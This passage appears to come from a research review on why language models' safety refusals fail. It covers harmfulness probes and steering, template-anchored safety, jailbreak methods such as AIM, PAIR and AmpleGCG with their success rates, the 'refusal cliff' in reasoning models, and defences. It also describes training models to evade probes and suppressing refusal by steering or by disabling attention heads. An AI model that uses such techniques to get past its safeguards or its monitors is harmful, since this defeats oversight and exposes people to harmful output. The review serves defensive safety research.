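Later work supports this proposal. Zhao and colleagues built a similar detector, Latent Guard, from a model's own representation of harm, and found that the signal remained largely unchanged after malicious fine-tuning. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. To check that the signal affects the model's judgement, they gave models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction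 generally left it at "No".

Chen and colleagues also used the safety neurons to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its answer would be harmful. Their detector averaged 79.4% accuracy on datasets it was not trained on, which is probably too low to rely on alone.

A company that hosts fine-tuned models could run a probe on them, but a person running an open model at home can leave it out. An attacker might also train the model to evade the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes, then fitted new probes to check whether the target property was still detectable. A company could also fit new probes to each customer's model, but it would lose the convenience of training them only once.

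### Why steering may fail

Leong and colleagues were less hopeful about steering, including methods like toxification reversal. In the attacked models, the upper layers promoted compliant words strongly enough to overwhelm refusal signals from lower layers. The upper layers might also overwhelm a steering vector added in an earlier layer, but the researchers didn't test this.

The closest test is in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), which steered three models that had become less safe after being trained as agents. Adding a vector at intermediate layers made all three refuse more harmful tasks, so the later layers didn't fully override it. But the effect was small for Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two models also refused more harmless tasks. The researchers judged the method impractical for that reason.

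*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) is about steering that developers build permanently into a model's weights. Routine fine-tuning sometimes brought back the old behaviour while leaving the edit in place. Leong's warning would lead us to expect this, although the researchers didn't test whether the steering direction still influenced the restored behaviour.

Steering closer to the output might avoid the problem. When Tian and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B away from refusal at layer 27, near the end of the network, its compliance with harmful requests rose from about 10% to 63%. But restoring refusal after an attack may be harder than suppressing it in a model that still refuses.

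## Why refusal depends on a few tokens before the answer

Jailbreaks work on models whose weights are intact, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain them. Leong's two safety papers from 2025 look for the weakness in the fixed tokens just before the answer. These are the template tokens in an ordinary chat model and the tokens that close the chain of thought in a reasoning model.

Leong and colleagues call the first idea template-anchored safety alignment. They hypothesize that whether an aligned model refuses depends mainly on information collected at its template tokens, and that this makes the model easier to jailbreak.

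An older explanation is that safety alignment is shallow, a claim that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made in 2024. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) defines shallow alignment as alignment that shows up mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of the reply. An attacker who gets the model past those tokens has got past most of its safety training. Template anchoring is about what happens before the reply starts, so both explanations can be true, and reliance on the template might be one reason why alignment is shallow. Researchers still use the older explanation. For example, *SafeSteer* (2026) uses it to explain why Llama-3-8B-Instruct fails to keep up a refusal deeper into a reply.

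### Evidence for template anchoring

Leong and colleagues studied six models: the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In Llama 3, the template region is five tokens long and includes the word "assistant" and a blank line.

They first measured attention. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length, and added up the attention that each head, working at the last input token, gave to the instruction and to the template. The shift for each region is a simple difference:

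shift = average attention on harmful requests − average attention on harmless requests

Across the models, the heads with the largest shifts tended to move attention from the instruction to the template. One head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct focused on the noun "tea" when given a harmless request, but on "assistant" when given a harmful one.

Llama-2-7B-Chat fits the pattern less well. On harmful requests, the instruction's share of attention fell by 0.178 on average, but the template's share rose by only 0.025. Most of the rest went to the first token of the input, where attention heads often focus when there is nothing useful to retrieve.

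Attention to a region doesn't prove that a model uses the information there, so the researchers used activation patching. In a harmful request, they replaced the information that attention heads took from either the template or the instruction with the corresponding information from a harmless request, and a probe scored how far the model had moved towards complying. Patching the template changed the score substantially after only a few heads. Patching the instruction had little effect at first, and in most models its effect stayed much smaller than the template's as the researchers patched more heads.

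Because the template tokens are the same for every request, any information they contain about harm must have come from the instruction in earlier layers. The experiment shows that the last token gets this information mostly through the template tokens rather than directly from the instruction. This agrees with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, since the template lies between the two. However, the paired requests matched only in length, so each patch also carried over differences in topic. The near-identical pairs in Leong's 2024 study would have made a cleaner test.

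Interfering with the template region while the models wrote their replies also raised compliance with harmful requests, often by as much as established jailbreaks did. This interference requires access to the models' internals.

The effect may extend beyond official templates. In a small case study on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a quotation mark at the end of the user's prompt carried the harm signal in much the same way. Language models tend to store information about earlier text in punctuation, and a template may just be a reliable place to store it.

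### What jailbreaks do to the signal

Leong and colleagues then examined the template tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct during three kinds of jailbreak. AIM is a hand-written role-play prompt. PAIR uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request, and AmpleGCG uses a trained model to generate text that is added to the end of the request. At each layer and template token, a probe classified the internal vector as harmful or harmless.

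When an attack succeeded, a smaller share of the vectors counted as harmful at every template token. When it failed, the share was low in the early layers at the last few tokens, but rose sharply in the middle layers to about the level of an undisguised harmful request.

Successful jailbreaks therefore weaken the harm signal in the template. But the signal may already have been weak in the instruction, where the researchers didn't probe for it. A well-disguised request would also get past a model that based its refusal directly on the instruction. To show that reliance on the template causes the vulnerability, the researchers would need a comparison with a model that relies on it less.

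*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides separate evidence that these tokens matter. When researchers interrupted a harmful reply by repeating the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, the model started to refuse. Vectors at the inserted tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, while vectors at the last token of the reply did not. A model can evidently refuse deep into a reply if the right template tokens are there, which we wouldn't expect from the shallow account alone. The result also suggests a defence that relies more on the template, whereas Leong and colleagues wanted models to rely on it less.

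### Moving the safety check into the reply

Their remedy is to keep checking for harm while the model writes. They found that harmfulness probes from the template also worked on the first 50 tokens of a reply, provided they came from the middle layers. They applied one such probe to each new token and steered the model whenever the probe detected harm:

x_new = x + α · d, if x · d > λ

x_new = x, otherwise

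Here x is the internal vector, d is the harmfulness direction and α is the steering strength. The threshold λ is halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless replies. The method adds more harmfulness because this signal triggers refusal in an aligned model. Leong and colleagues call this detaching the safety mechanism from the template.

They tested it on requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and counted an attack as successful if the model complied.

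| Model | Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These reductions are large, but the test favours the defence. The researchers chose the probes using harmful replies from PAIR or AmpleGCG, then tested the defence against the same two attacks with different requests. AIM was the only attack not used to choose the probes, and it never worked on Llama even without the defence. The only evidence that the defence stops an unfamiliar attack is therefore the fall from 89.3% to 0.0% for AIM on Gemma.

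The paper, including its limitations section and appendices, doesn't test whether the steered models refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. Some of this seems likely, because a threshold halfway between two averages will usually misclassify a few harmless replies. The paper also doesn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and looks for harmful replies that score below the threshold.

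Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It leaves the model's learned shortcut in place, and they expect a robust fix will have to come from training. They acknowledge that some aligned models may not have the problem.

### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model has a second boundary, between its chain of thought and its answer. In October 2025, Yin, Leong and colleagues reported that many poorly aligned reasoning models lose their refusal at this boundary.

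They measured this with the refusal score, their probe's estimate of how likely the model is to refuse. They trained the probe on last-layer vectors at the final token of the fixed text that closes the reasoning. The training examples were refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

The researchers then computed the score at every token. On harmful requests, it stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the closing tokens, just before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. They concluded that these models recognise harmful requests and form an intention to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention at the end of the reasoning.

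The probe's high scores during reasoning may partly reflect the harmfulness of the request, because every refusal in the training data came from a harmful prompt. In that case, a high score would mean only that the model had recognised the harm, and it might never have had an intention to refuse that could be suppressed. The researchers also trained the probe at the closing tokens, so its accuracy there doesn't guarantee that it works in the middle of a chain of thought.

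Yin and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the model. They found a small set of attention heads that lower the refusal score, which they call refusal suppression heads. Switching off 3% of the model's heads brought attack success below 10%. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but they didn't generate answers at that setting because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

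This shows that some heads reduce refusal, whatever the probe measures during the reasoning. The intervention isn't a practical defence because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the same heads may serve other tasks, the rest of the network may compensate for their loss, and standard software doesn't support it. They tested it on harmful requests, which leaves open whether it also made the models refuse harmless ones.

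### Choosing training data by the size of the drop

Their more practical proposal is Cliff-as-a-Judge, which selects examples for further safety training. Each example gets a misalignment score:

misalignment score = highest refusal score during reasoning − final refusal score

If a request scores 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end, its misalignment score is 0.7. The method keeps the examples with the highest misalignment scores, on the theory that the model will learn the most from them.

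Yin and colleagues tried it on two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. They are an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama and a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen. The table shows attack success on JailbreakBench, which contains plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which disguises them.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
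|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword filter | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected by a language model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples, about 1.7% of the full set, produced most of the improvement, though training on the full set still gave safer results on every measure. The smaller set also reduced general ability less. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8B model's score fell from 42.7% to 41.7% after training on the 700 examples and to 40.7% after training on the full set.

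The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so the result may be due less to the selection method than to the small amount of training itself. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), gives some reason to suspect this. Yong and Bach added 50 randomly chosen safety examples to the training data of a different 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

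### Other places where refusal might fail

Yong and Bach also explain the failure differently, saying that models reason their way into complying. When a model is asked how to steal customers' card details, its reasoning may assume that the user is a security professional, although nothing in the request suggests it. This happened after training on mathematics or code, with no jailbreak from the user.

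They examined 102 such cases in the reasoning model s1.1-7B. After such a sentence, the model's internal measure of harmfulness fell by 2.9 points on average and its measure of compliance rose by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, both measures barely moved. Steering the model back towards perceiving harm made it refuse more often. This is good evidence that the content of the reasoning matters, and that some of the loss occurs well before the closing tokens. But such excuses accounted for only 20% to 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, so there may be other causes. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) also describes models first recognising harm and then overriding that judgement in later steps.

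*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) locates the drop at the start of the reasoning instead. It compares R1-distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful requests, the refusal signal fell sharply at the first generated token in the R1-distilled models but stayed strong in the chat models. Making "Safety" the first word of the reasoning cut attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model.

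The first token clearly influences the outcome, but the drop in signal there can't decide it alone. The models nearly always opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, and the 8B model's signal also dropped on harmless requests. Part of the drop may just reflect how these models begin to reason.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied the text instead of an internal signal. They generated several chains of thought for each request and several answers from each chain. With the chain fixed, the answers varied much less between refusal and compliance. What happens at the closing tokens must therefore depend heavily on the reasoning before them.

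For some requests, the first sentence of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it complied. When reasoning about identity theft, the 8B R1 model complied almost every time it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" and refused every time it began with "someone is asking me how". The researchers picked requests on which the model was inconsistent, so this probably overstates how often one sentence has this effect.

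In *When Thinking Backfires* (ICLR 2026), Yan, Xu and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. They found that reasoning and safety become entangled in the same neurons, and that stronger entanglement goes with greater loss of safety. They also identified attention heads that support refusal by attending less to the reasoning. When they switched reasoning off in Qwen3-4B, many heads attended to the empty reasoning tags just before the answer. Tokens at this boundary can apparently help a model refuse as well as stop it from refusing.

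These accounts are partly compatible. A model could start with a weak refusal signal, recognise the harm as it reasons, reason its way out of refusing, and lose the remaining signal at the end. The results of Yang and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, because both studied R1-distilled models but one found a low signal where the other found a high one. Yang and colleagues averaged over all layers and took their refusal directions from the related chat models, while Yin and colleagues used one probe on the last layer. Applying both methods to the same replies would show whether they measure the same thing.

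The success of a remedy doesn't settle the question either, because very different remedies work. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to refuse before they reason. Yang and colleagues trained a single artificial token to place at the start of the reasoning, which cut the 7B model's attack success on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 4.8%. It also raised the model's over-refusal score from 13.2 to 37.2, a drawback that the results for Cliff-as-a-Judge don't cover.

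Much of this evidence comes from the R1-distilled models, which have no documented safety training of their own. When Yamaguchi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome instead emerged gradually over the chain of thought. They warn that findings on distilled models may not transfer, although GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, so the difference may not come from training. Yin and colleagues studied models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Skywork and Phi families. A model like GPT-OSS-20B would be a good test of whether the refusal cliff persists after explicit safety training.
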